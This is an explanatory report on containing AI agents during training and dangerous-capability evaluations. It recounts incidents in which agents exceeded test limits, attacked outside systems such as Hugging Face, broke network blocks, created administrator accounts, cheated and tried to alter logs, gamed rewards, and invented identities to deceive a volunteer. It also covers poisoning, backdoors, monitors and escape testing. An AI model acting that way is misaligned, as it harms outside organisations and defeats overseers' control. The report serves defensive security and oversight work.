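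Anthropic found these cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. It searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems. Spot checks would probably have missed all six, since a random 1% sample of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of records that contained the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

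Irregular's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its first three cases. Irregular may mean the mistake over internet access that the cases shared, but its post doesn't give enough detail to tell. An expert quoted by The Record complained that outsiders could not test any of the post's claims.

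### Internet access by mistake and on purpose

According to the instructions for Irregular's tests, there was no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither noticed until the July review. A simple check before each run would probably have caught the mistake, because the connection was open whether or not an agent misused it. Irregular had to look for misconduct that occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs full of legitimate hacking.

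AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Agents went beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs, including 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, and the volunteer refused. AISI's sandboxes held throughout and no agent tried to break out of them, so stronger virtual machines would not have prevented these incidents.

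Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it could make a dangerous model look safe. This argument is reasonable for tests of how a model researches a target or adapts its plan to what it finds online, but much weaker when the agent only needs tools, which staff can install in advance. Testers can also build a small imitation of the internet from saved web pages and a fake package registry. This takes work and is less realistic, but the agent can attack it without harming anyone outside.

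When a question requires the open internet, testers should have to justify the access and restrict it to named sites. Even a short list carries some risk, because AISI's agents did most of their damage through GitHub, a site that many testers would allow. Read-only access would have prevented much of the damage.

### Configuration errors or misbehaving models

Anthropic first described its cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, so on this view it had some reason to treat everything it reached as part of the exercise. Irregular still takes a similar position, saying that the real website lacked common protections, that most frontier models could have broken into it, and that the incident shows nothing notable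 about any particular model's behaviour.

Anthropic changed its mind after a longer investigation. It now says the Claude models showed biased reasoning, by discounting evidence that the systems were real, and were reckless in pursuing their task. It also says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The evidence for this change is fairly strong. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same results one at a time, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic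 added clues that it had no authorisation.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This difference between models in the same environment suggests that configuration was not the whole explanation. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the percentages are less reliable as predictions of real behavior.

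OpenAI blames both its models and its environment. Its agents were cheating on their test, and some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, then did it anyway. Other agents saw the message board and declined to take part. OpenAI also says it should have applied more of its product safeguards and responded sooner to early warnings. The case for blaming configuration is weakest here, because OpenAI had blocked direct internet access and the agents broke through the block. However, a shared login and a repository with its own internet connection made the escape easier.

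AISI also accepts part of the blame, because mistakes in its instructions led agents in some runs to conclude that they could not solve the task without exceeding the limits. But agents also exceeded the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Both readings are partly right, and they matter for different decisions. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the same is true of AISI's. A security team can fix a network in days and check the result, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will stop at the right moment. The team should therefore treat every such incident as a containment failure. The people deciding whether to release the model should treat it as evidence about behaviour, because customers will connect the model to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's later account deserves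 more trust than its first, partly because it rests on more evidence and is less flattering to the company's product.

### Setting up a dangerous-capability evaluation

Sandboxes should have no network access by default. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators allow one connection, to the service that runs the model. They also require the keys for that service to be kept outside the sandbox, so that an agent that takes over the sandbox can't steal them.

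The targets should be simulated and have names that can't belong to anyone. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company name is unused, but it missed an obscure website. Somebody can also register a matching name after the check. Internet standards reserve the endings ".test" and ".example", so no public website can use them. A target called "northbank.test" is slightly less realistic, but an agent that looks for it on the open internet will find nothing.

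Every password and key in a run's environment should work only in that environment, belong to that run alone and expire when the run ends. Agents will try any credential they find, including the one that lets them install software. Separate credentials also help investigators trace each action to a specific run.

Tasks should be solvable within the rules. Before the July incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. AISI's open-source software for building cyber evaluations encourages testers to verify that tasks are solvable. This is difficult when the evaluation tests whether a model can do something no human has done. In that case, the agent needs a permitted way to give up, such as a command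 that reports the task as impossible and ends the run.

The agent's instructions should list the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that the agent has no access. The instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, whereas a false claim gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as fake.

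Testers should then check the isolation before every run. A script inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside address, a neighbouring sandbox and each internal service. To look for unknown flaws, which this script won't find, Anthropic recommends asking the model under test to examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. The model must have no internet access during the attempt, and people must supervise it closely, ideally with the whole test inside a second sandbox. Thorough testing beforehand is worthwhile because an agent may otherwise find the same flaw in the middle of thousands of unattended runs.

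Finally, testers need a written rule for when to stop an evaluation. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the package repository to communicate and move through the network. Staff decided that the evaluation didn't have to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. If a rule had required the evaluation to end after any contact between sandboxes, the decision wouldn't have depended on staff who may not have known how much it mattered.

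### The cyber-capable model at the invented laboratory

The invented laboratory's cyber-capable model learns by attempting thousands of hacking tasks, so nearly all of its training is also a dangerous-capability test. The project already has its own air-gapped network in Tier 4. The laboratory reserves a group of computers for the hacking tasks and runs each attempt in a new micro virtual machine, which it destroys afterwards.

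The model runs on different machines from the code it writes. A small relay passes commands to the sandbox and returns the results as text. Attempts share the relay, so it keeps a separate channel for each one and stores nothing that another attempt could read. The grader also sits outside the sandbox and receives only the finished answer. There is no package repository, so if an attempt fails because a package is missing, staff add it to the next batch.

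The practice targets are two fictional companies with ".test" names, and each attempt gets its own passwords. A script checks the isolation before every batch. Every month, and whenever tests show a clear gain in skill, the team asks the newest checkpoint to try to escape from a sandbox inside another sandbox. The team has to repeat the test because, after more training, the model may be able to escape a sandbox that contained an earlier checkpoint.

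An attempt ends automatically if the agent tries to contact anything except its target and the relay. The laboratory then discards the attempt instead of giving it a low score, since a penalty could teach the model to hide such behaviour from the monitor. If two sandboxes exchange data, or if anything reaches the wider Tier 4 network, the whole project stops. Only a manager outside the project can restart it.

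The laboratory also wants an independent contractor to test the model. The contractor would normally connect to the model over the internet from its own environment, but the air gap prevents this. Its staff instead bring their tasks to the laboratory, which checks the tasks and runs them in its own sandboxes while the contractor watches and receives the results. This makes the contractor less independent, because it relies on an environment that belongs to the company it is assessing. To compensate, it can inspect the configuration and repeat any run it doubts.

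These tests may underestimate what the model can do, since a criminal who stole it would have internet access, which the laboratory's agents lack. The laboratory therefore reports each score as a minimum and does not move the project to a lower tier on the basis of a low score alone.

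## Moving data, code and models between environments

The hypothetical laboratory's Tier 4 networks have no outside connection, but staff must still bring in training data and software and take out results. Information leaks between tiers during these transfers because each one is a deliberate exception to the isolation, and a transferred file gets only the protection of its destination.

The main danger of an inward transfer is bringing in something harmful, so staff check where the file came from and what it might do. Before an outward transfer, they check how sensitive the file is, who will receive it and whether that person needs it, because the main danger is revealing a secret. Both kinds of check are needed because a file can pass one and fail the other, as when a virus scanner finds nothing wrong with a document that describes the flagship's training recipe.

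### Screening outside data

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets out a procedure for all data from outside:

1. The data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems.
2. Automated detectors look for poisoned training examples, jailbreak attempts and other content meant to manipulate a model.
3. Data that passes may go in. Data that the detectors flag, fail to process or find ambiguous goes into quarantine.
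4. People review the quarantined data and release or reject it. If there is too much to read, they review a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work.
5. Staff keep samples of any attacks they find and record which version of the detectors screened each data set, so that they can scan it again when detection improves.

The screening covers anything a model might read, including prompts, code, configuration files, images and sound. For example, a comment hidden in a program could instruct an AI code reviewer to approve the program.

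Human review limits how sensitive the detectors can be. If they flag 0.1% of ten million documents, reviewers have 10,000 to read. At two minutes each, that takes 333 hours, or about eight weeks for one person. If they flagged 1%, the review would take one person more than a year and a half. The draft therefore lets a laboratory set stricter thresholds for riskier material, such as training data and infrastructure code.

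The weakest point is data that passes the detectors. The draft's overview seems to call for human review of all outside data, but its detailed rules require it only for quarantined data. A poisoned document that fools the detectors would therefore enter without human review. According to *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, attackers can plant such material on web pages that developers will later collect. Carefully chosen examples can give a model a backdoor that activates only under specific conditions.

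Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best available measures are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require companies to invest in detection research but are unsure whether it will produce the necessary breakthroughs. A detector that caught 90% of 300 poisoned documents would still miss 30. Staging is still worthwhile because it stops known malware and clumsy attacks, but it doesn't make data from the open web trustworthy.

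A laboratory can also prepare in case it discovers a poisoned data source only after training on it has begun. NIST's AI supplement to its general guidance on secure software, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), recommends checking the origin and integrity of data before use and recording which data has no known origin. It also recommends that companies decide in advance when they would stop using a model and return to an earlier version. If the laboratory records when each data set entered training, it can return to the last checkpoint before the poisoned data and repeat only the training after that point.

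Models from outside need screening too. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the NSA and its partners warned of malware in weights files and serialization attacks, which exploit how programs save and load models. Files in some formats can run code as soon as a program opens them. In the staging area, the laboratory can convert a downloaded model to a format that holds only numbers. This removes any hidden code but leaves any backdoor the model learned in training.

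### Packages and code

A build system that always fetches the newest version of a package may fetch one that an attacker published an hour ago. The laboratory avoids this by pinning, listing the exact version of each package and its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the file, its hash will no longer match the one on the list, and the build will stop. The list also has to include the packages that each package depends on.

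Pinning also blocks security fixes, so staff need to review the list regularly and have a faster process for urgent ones. To update an entry, they download and test the new version in the staging area, then replace the old hash.

The laboratory's own code moves to a higher tier through a process called promotion:

1. An engineer submits a change, and somebody else reviews it.
2. A build machine with no internet connection produces the program from the reviewed code and the pinned packages.
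3. Automated tests run on that program in a lower tier.
4. If it passes, a signing service adds a digital signature, using a key that the engineer cannot reach.
5. Machines in the higher tier check the signature and refuse to run any program without one.

Staff should promote the same file they tested. If they rebuild the program in the higher tier, a changed package or setting could produce a file that nobody has tested.

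Booth and colleagues expect companies to check all code for flaws before use, whether people or AI wrote it. They suggest considering human approval for checks above a chosen level of risk. The invented laboratory requires human approval for anything that will run beside Tier 4 weights, because a model that inserted a flaw might also overlook it when reviewing the code.

SP 800-218A extends ordinary software protections to weights, training pipelines and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It recommends storing reward models separately from the models they train, so that an intruder who reaches one doesn't automatically reach the other. But it is "not a checklist", and it doesn't cover deploying or operating finished systems. NIST is revising the general guidance SP 800-218A supplements, in a December draft by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), *Secure Software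 Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*.

How far software methods work for models is debatable. Anthropic argued in 2023 that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software. It recommended combining NIST's framework with Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a standard for recording how software was built, to give each deployed model a chain of custody back to its developer. Booth and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that the final weights exist only after training and that companies can't fully track everything that shaped them.

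The caution seems justified, because an auditor who doubts an ordinary program can often rebuild it from source code and compare the results, but nobody will repeat a flagship model's training run to check its weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) separates claims about a model's integrity from claims about its provenance. A signature can show very reliably that a weights file hasn't changed since a named person or company signed it, but the reliability of a claim about how the company trained the model depends on the quality of the company's records.

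### Results, logs and checkpoints going out

Small results in a fixed format are the easiest to release. A table of twelve three-digit scores can carry about 120 bits, enough for an attacker to hide a password but not a page of text. A one-gigabyte log can carry 8 billion bits. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest combining results inside the weight enclave and sending out only the information people need.

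Logs stay in their tier by default because they may contain attack code, keys or dangerous answers. An engineer outside the tier who needs to diagnose a fault can request an excerpt. Software removes anything that looks like a password or key, and then someone who knows the project reads the rest, because the software is unlikely to recognise a secret training method described in ordinary words.

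The invented laboratory requires these approvals for transfers out of Tier 4:

| What leaves | Form | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and charts | Fixed format, with a size limit | Software; a project member reviews a weekly sample |
| Log excerpt | Text with secrets removed | A project member and a security officer |
| Finished model for product servers | Signed and encrypted weights | The project owner, a custodian and a manager outside the project |
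| Checkpoint for an outside evaluator | Signed and encrypted weights on a drive | The same three people, after checking the receiver |

A model for customers has to run on machines connected to the internet. The laboratory sends only the finished version, without earlier checkpoints or the saved state needed to resume training. Thieves who broke into the product servers could still steal the model, but they would find it harder to continue training it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that someone could alter weights during transfer or storage, and that changing a few of them might have little noticeable effect. The servers therefore check the model file's signature before loading it, and RAND recommends checking the integrity of the weights regularly after that.

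The laboratory also keeps a register of every copy of its weights. Each entry gives the copy's hash, tier, location, custodian and expiry date, and the model it came from. Every copy that leaves has its own encryption key, so the laboratory can withdraw one copy without affecting the others. A search by hash finds only exact duplicates, so the laboratory relies on the recorded source model to find altered versions.

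### When a drive replaces the network

The SL5 draft requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for an enclave's bandwidth cap. A courier who delivers one terabyte a day averages 93 megabits per second, 93 times the rate that a one-megabit-per-second cap allows. Drives bypass the cap, so the laboratory has to control them as strictly as the cap controls the network. It numbers its drives, locks them away and allows only one machine in each enclave to write to them, with two people present. It also never lets a drive that has brought data into an enclave leave again.

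Drives are also the obvious way to deliver a model to a network with no outside connection. OpenAI had announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network. According to the newsletter article *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative had brought the weights in May in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security officers. The Los Alamos announcement supports the newsletter's account of the destination, but the newsletter is the only source for the briefcases.

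### A checkpoint goes to an outside evaluator

Suppose a government institute wants to test the model in the invented laboratory's biological-risk evaluation. Some of its questions are classified, so it can't bring them to the laboratory, and it wants to fine-tune the model to find out what a determined thief could achieve. Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to weights, and for most evaluators the laboratory would insist on that. Here it agrees to send one checkpoint:

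1. **Request.** The project owner names the checkpoint, the tests, the people who will run them and the end date, and explains why indirect access won't do.
2. **Check of the receiver.** A security officer visits the institute and confirms that its building, network and staff vetting match Tier 4. The contract forbids further copies without permission and requires the institute to report any breach at once.
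3. **Approval.** The project owner, a custodian and a manager outside the project each sign. Any of them can refuse.
4. **Encryption.** Two custodians export the checkpoint, sign it and encrypt it with a new key. They enter the copy in the register.
5. **Transport.** Two couriers carry the drive in a sealed case. They don't have the key, so a thief who took the case would get only encrypted data.
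6. **Arrival.** The institute checks the seal and the drive's number, then screens the drive in its own staging area. It checks the signature and confirms that the encrypted file's hash matches the one in the register.
7. **Proof of the environment.** The institute's machine produces an attestation that includes a random number from the laboratory, which shows that the proof is new. The laboratory checks it.
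8. **Release of the key.** The laboratory encrypts the key so that only that machine can use it. The key and the proof are small enough to carry across the air gap on separate media.
9. **Testing.** The institute runs its tests and records every version of the model that it creates. Its signed report goes through the laboratory's staging area like any other outside data.
10. **Deletion.** The institute destroys the key, wipes the machines and returns the drive. It also deletes backups, fine-tuned versions and any logs that the contract doesn't let it keep, then signs a list of what it destroyed. The laboratory closes the entry in its register.

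Attestation doesn't show who is standing beside the machine, so the visit in step 2 is still necessary.

Deletion is the least certain step. Destroying the key makes the encrypted file useless, but fine-tuned versions may have their own keys, and nobody can rule out other copies. The three approvers should therefore approve the transfer only if they would trust the institute to protect the checkpoint indefinitely.

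### Moving a project to a lower tier

Suppose the institute finds that the model adds little to what a textbook provides. This was the laboratory's condition for moving the project to Tier 3. The owner proposes the change, and two people rate the project again, as they did at the start. But the finding is about the model, and the project contains much more than that. Staff use the register to list everything the project has produced and rate each item:

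| Item | New tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tested version without refusals | 3 | The finding applies to it directly |
| Compressed copy of that version | 3 | It has the same abilities or slightly weaker ones |
| Version with extra training in biology | 4 | The extra training may have made it more dangerous |
| Expert answers and graded attempts | 4, until a biologist has read them | They may explain a dangerous procedure even if the model can't |
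| Overall scores | 2 | They reveal no procedure |
| Backups and old checkpoints | Deleted, or 3 after a check | Nobody may remember what they contain |

If staff lowered the tier of the whole folder at once, they would also lower the tier of the specially trained version and the expert answers. For this reason, lowering a parent model's tier never automatically lowers the tier of models derived from it.

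A model may also have to stay in a high tier because of its training data. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict them to people who are already allowed to see that data. A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so moving it to a lower tier could reveal documents from the higher one. The laboratory would have to test for this before moving the model.

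Lowering a project's tier is hard to reverse, because returning a model to Tier 4 won't remove copies that researchers have already made on less protected machines. The laboratory therefore waits two weeks after the decision so that anyone on the project can object. It then sends each approved item through the normal outward checks. The drives that held the project stay in Tier 4 until staff wipe or destroy them, since they may still contain deleted files.

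## Running the tiers: monitoring, incident response and changes of level

A tier's protections weaken in daily use. An engineer opens a connection to fix a fault and forgets to close it, or two teams make changes that are harmless on their own but together create a path to the internet. OpenAI concluded from the July escape that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because such gaps appear by accident and groups of agents can find them very quickly. The laboratory has to keep checking that each tier still works as intended, and be able to stop work when one doesn't.

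### Routine checks

The invented laboratory uses the following timetable. The intervals are its own choices and not an industry standard.

| Task | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Central copy, kept for a year | Write-once copy that project staff can't change | The same, stored and read inside the air gap |
| Review of standing access | Every six months | Every month | Every week |
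| Urgent security patches | Within a week | Within two days | Within a day, or the exposed jobs stop |
| Exfiltration test | Once a year | Every three months | Every month, and after any change to the network |
| Test of the automatic stop | None | Every month | Every week |

Logs help investigators only if nobody can alter them. OpenAI found that models taking its hacking test sometimes tried to erase or change their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. In later guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI suggests write-once storage for records of what agents do. This also stops staff from editing the records by mistake.

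A connection that carries logs out of an environment can become an escape route. After July, OpenAI kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI's test agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and the flaws gave them limited internet access. For this reason, the invented laboratory's security staff read Tier 4 logs inside Tier 4.

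In a review of standing access, staff list every account that can open weights or change the cluster, and remove those that no longer need that access. Accounts that belong to programs are easy to overlook because an unused backup program, for example, has no manager to notice its account. Anthropic reduced both human and automated accounts with standing access in 2026. Reviewers should start from the accounts that exist on the machines, because a list of approved accounts won't show any that an intruder has added. After the July incident, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

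Patching promptly closes known flaws, such as the one that agents used to take over an OpenAI machine on 19 July, but not flaws that nobody has recognised. OpenAI's agents later found an unrecognised flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February without knowing that it was a security problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They did not release a new version at the time, so a laboratory that installed every official update would still have been vulnerable.

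An exfiltration test checks whether someone could secretly take data out. Staff put a worthless file the size of a real checkpoint in the environment, ask a team to get it out, and record how much gets out, by which route, and how long an alarm takes to sound. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has its strongest models do similar work continuously, trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

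OpenAI ran such attacks on isolated copies of its infrastructure. This is safer because a successful escape harms nobody, but a copy may lack a misconfiguration that exists in the real environment. The invented laboratory therefore also runs a simpler test on its real environment, using human testers and a worthless file.

### How OpenAI stopped and restarted its work

OpenAI's response in July began with an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with its package repository. At first nobody linked this to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed three days earlier. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.

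In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. They then stopped the hacking test, wiped the machines they knew agents had compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster. They also blocked all outgoing connections from the service that ran the sandboxes.

It took longer to find every copy of the models. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of research models responsible for the incident had stopped and that its weights were locked down. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

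Meanwhile, OpenAI was reviewing the stopped workloads on its research clusters one by one.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | How the stop ended |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution and internet tools for frontier models on research clusters | Immediately after the July incident | Some workloads resumed under new controls; many were still waiting for migration on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Resumed after OpenAI had strengthened the environments and extended monitoring |
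| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted under new safety and security requirements |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | OpenAI gave no end date |
| Reinforcement learning and internal inference with frontier models | From 20 September | Resumed on 1 October after further tests and repairs |

A broad stop was sensible because responders could not know on the first day which shared services the agents had reached. Reviewing each workload was slower than reopening the cluster all at once, but safe jobs didn't have to wait for dangerous ones. OpenAI didn't say in its August account how many workloads it reviewed or what test each had to pass, so outsiders can't judge how strict the review was.

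### Alerts and the power to stop a job

By November, OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. Detectors that need little compute run continuously and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system first detects something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within the next 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

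This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the job to continue. In June, staff who knew that agents were communicating through the package repository let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the activity was harmless. The rule can't help with activity that the detectors miss, since the first 30 minutes begin only when the system detects something.

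According to OpenAI, the overhead of roughly 20% on monitored inference varies considerably between workloads. If generating attempts takes 60% of the compute in a reinforcement learning run, monitoring them at 20% overhead would add about 12% to the whole run.

False alarms also take up staff time. If a run makes 10,000 attempts a day and the system wrongly raises a top-priority alert for one in 1,000, it pages staff ten times a day. After several false alarms, staff may dismiss the next alert too quickly. The laboratory can reduce this risk by rotating who is on call and by pausing only the suspicious attempt while staff investigate, unless there are signs that the attempt has reached another system.

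At the invented laboratory, any one person on call can stop a job without asking the project's owner, and nobody faces a penalty for a mistaken stop. Restarting takes longer because a manager outside the project has to agree. The person on call also needs a tested way to cut the job's network connection, since the software that normally stops jobs may be broken or under attack.

OpenAI's automatic stop for a training run failed on 20 September, after the agent being trained found a misconfigured DNS service and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that monitoring caught this in less than 15 minutes and that a person began to review it soon afterwards. Somebody cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection was faster than OpenAI's target, but the stop was much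 slower than its rule for serious alerts would require.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed frontier reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. During the pause, its test agents found ways to escape from virtual machines and exchange messages between isolated tasks. OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its shutdown systems. It does not plan to resume training the model that contacted the chatbot.

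OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of stored web pages on which models can still learn to search and browse. The company says this will continue until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review, and had not verified the repairs when Reuters reported on them in October.

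### Why alerts can't replace limits on egress

If an alert and a review each take 30 minutes, data could escape for an hour. The table shows how much could leave in that hour, and in the shorter and longer times from September. The figures are only illustrative because OpenAI's times concern model activity, not network traffic alarms.

| Outbound limit | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
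| 10 Gbit/s | 1.1 TB | 4.5 TB | 11 TB |
| 100 Mbit/s | 11 GB | 45 GB | 113 GB |
| 1 Mbit/s | 113 MB | 450 MB | 1.1 GB |

The amount of data a thief can copy before being stopped is the transfer rate multiplied by the time, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. At 10 gigabits per second, an hour is 10 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 4,500 gigabytes, or 4.5 terabytes, which is more than four copies of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. The thief would have a full copy within 15 minutes. At one megabit per second, the thief would have less than 0.05% of the model after an hour.

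The laboratory can use the same calculation in reverse to limit the transfer rate. If it is prepared to lose at most 1% of this model, or 10 gigabytes, before staff stop a theft, a one-hour response allows about 22 megabits per second, and a response of two and a half hours allows about 9. The limit should be based on the slowest response in recent drills, since a thief won't choose a moment when everything works. A theft that nobody notices could continue for months, so it requires a much lower limit.

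Alerts are still necessary because a cap on outbound traffic hardly slows the theft of small secrets or attacks on other systems. Staff who respond quickly can't undo the theft of a password, but they can change it before the thief makes much use of it.

### Anthropic's freeze and its later pauses

Anthropic's biggest interruption came before the July incidents, in early April 2026, when its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other changes, Anthropic set its clusters to block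 all outgoing traffic by default.

Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Staff had been creating training tasks faster than reviewers could check them. Wrong settings had also caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its real reasoning. During the freeze, the company rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. It flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems such as broken tasks and ways for the model to cheat.

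After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Previously, it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records after the fact. It now has an automatic monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed cyber evaluations and most reinforcement learning, but some environments still needed a manual review and others a better monitor.

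A freeze on changes suits many small defects because reviewers can catch up while no new work arrives. It does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so OpenAI had to stop its affected jobs. The exit criteria are worth copying in either case, since they give engineers a reason to finish repairs and make it harder for managers to pull them off that work early. But they cover only the problems someone thought to include. Anthropic acknowledges that its spring work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, which is where its models exceeded their permitted bounds.

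### Raising a project's tier while it is running

Suppose the invented laboratory is using reinforcement learning to train a coding model in Tier 3. A test of the latest checkpoint suggests that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them, which would put it in Tier 4. The run has six days left. The laboratory proceeds as follows:

1. The project's owner and a security officer raise the tier provisionally on the same day, because they can't rule out the higher rating.
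2. Staff cut the job's network connections and tools, save a checkpoint and stop the job. Project work that already meets Tier 4's requirements can continue.
3. A custodian uses the register to find every copy of the weights, including compressed and fine-tuned versions. Staff move the copies they need to Tier 4 under new encryption keys and delete the rest.
4. The access system cancels all existing permissions. People who still need access apply again under Tier 4's rules, and staff replace the project's passwords.
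5. The security officer reviews each workload and decides whether to move it, change it first or cancel it. Tests of the model's dangerous abilities come first.
6. Engineers rebuild the approved workloads in Tier 4 from reviewed code. They don't copy the old machines, which could contain changes made by the model.
7. Testers check the isolation, run an exfiltration test and trigger a practice alert to make sure that the job really stops.
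8. A manager outside the project approves a small run, then the full one if the small run goes well.
9. Investigators search the old logs for earlier misconduct, because the model may have had the ability for weeks before the test revealed it.

OpenAI followed a similar course with Astra, pausing only the work that fell short of its stricter controls. It also worked at a smaller scale before restarting its largest run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. At the invented laboratory, this documentation would list the evidence from steps 7 and 9, so the manager doesn't have to rely on the project team's assurance.

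The search in step 9 can be extensive. By late October, OpenAI's review of past activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. If investigators find that training taught the model to misbehave, the laboratory may have to restart from an older checkpoint. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards.

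### Costs and exceptions

If the coding model uses 10,000 chips at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, leaving them idle while the project waits costs $480,000 a day, or about $6.7 million over two weeks. The loss is smaller if the chips can do other work that fits in Tier 3. The project also needs free machines in Tier 4, where the laboratory can't borrow them from another network. The laboratory keeps a small reserve there for testing newly raised projects, so tests that might justify a lower rating don't have to wait for the migration to finish.

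The project's leader will probably ask for an exception because the run has only six days left, migration may take ten, and the test result could be wrong. Moving a project also carries risks, such as leaving forgotten copies behind. The manager should still refuse, because the model writes and runs code throughout the training and could use its suspected new ability for six days in an environment that the laboratory no longer trusts to contain it.

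An exception would be easier to defend for a pretraining run, in which the model has no tools. The laboratory could cut the outgoing connections, restrict access to the checkpoints and let the run finish where it is. The exception would expire on the sixth day even if the run had fallen behind schedule.

Staff can also grant an exception in effect by dismissing a warning. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The invented laboratory requires someone outside the project to confirm each dismissal of a serious alert, and security staff recheck a sample of the dismissals every month.

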